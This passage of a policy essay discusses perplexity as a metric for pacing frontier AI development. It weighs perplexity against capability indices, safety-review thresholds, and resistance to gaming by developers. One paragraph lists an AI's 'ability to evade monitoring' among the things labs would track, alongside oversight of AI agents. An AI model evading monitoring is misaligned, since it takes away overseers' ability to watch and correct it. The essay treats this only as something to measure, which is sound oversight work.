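Perplexity has a practical advantage over the tests in earlier sections because it needs no scaffold, tools, token budget, repeated attempts or language model to judge the answers. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Lorica observes that it has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls it a natural metric for limits in many plans to slow development.

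The meaning of any particular value is less clear. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki himself raises, including that perplexity is far removed from evaluations people can act on and that nobody knows how low it can go. Developers can't tell from a loss of 0.75 whether a model can attack a company's network, so they would still need capability evaluations, with all their conditions, to choose a limit.

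*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets out requirements for a different proposal, a limit on the computing power companies spend on making models more capable. Restricting the measured activity should slow progress substantially, the definition should hold up when companies try to get round it, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Perplexity could do well on expert agreement if everyone uses the same text and unit. Ivanov's estimate suggests that it would do moderately well on slowing progress. It does worst on resistance to gaming, unless auditors can inspect the training.

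According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already published figures on the share of research done by AI, the oversight of its agents and its use of computing power, along with a plan to give outside evaluators access to internal systems. Each of these measures needs its own protocol. Even the capability index varies with who calculates it, since Epoch AI scores o3 at 147 and Kaplan's version scores it at 149.

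Pachocki and Kaplan are closer than their exchange suggests, because Pachocki also asks for "other measurements" and Kaplan doesn't reject loss altogether. How developers combine the measures may matter more than which they choose. Suppose a safety review were required when a model's loss fell below 0.89 or its index rose above 145. GPT-4.5 would have triggered the review through its loss and o3 through its index. If the rule had required both conditions, neither model would have triggered it.
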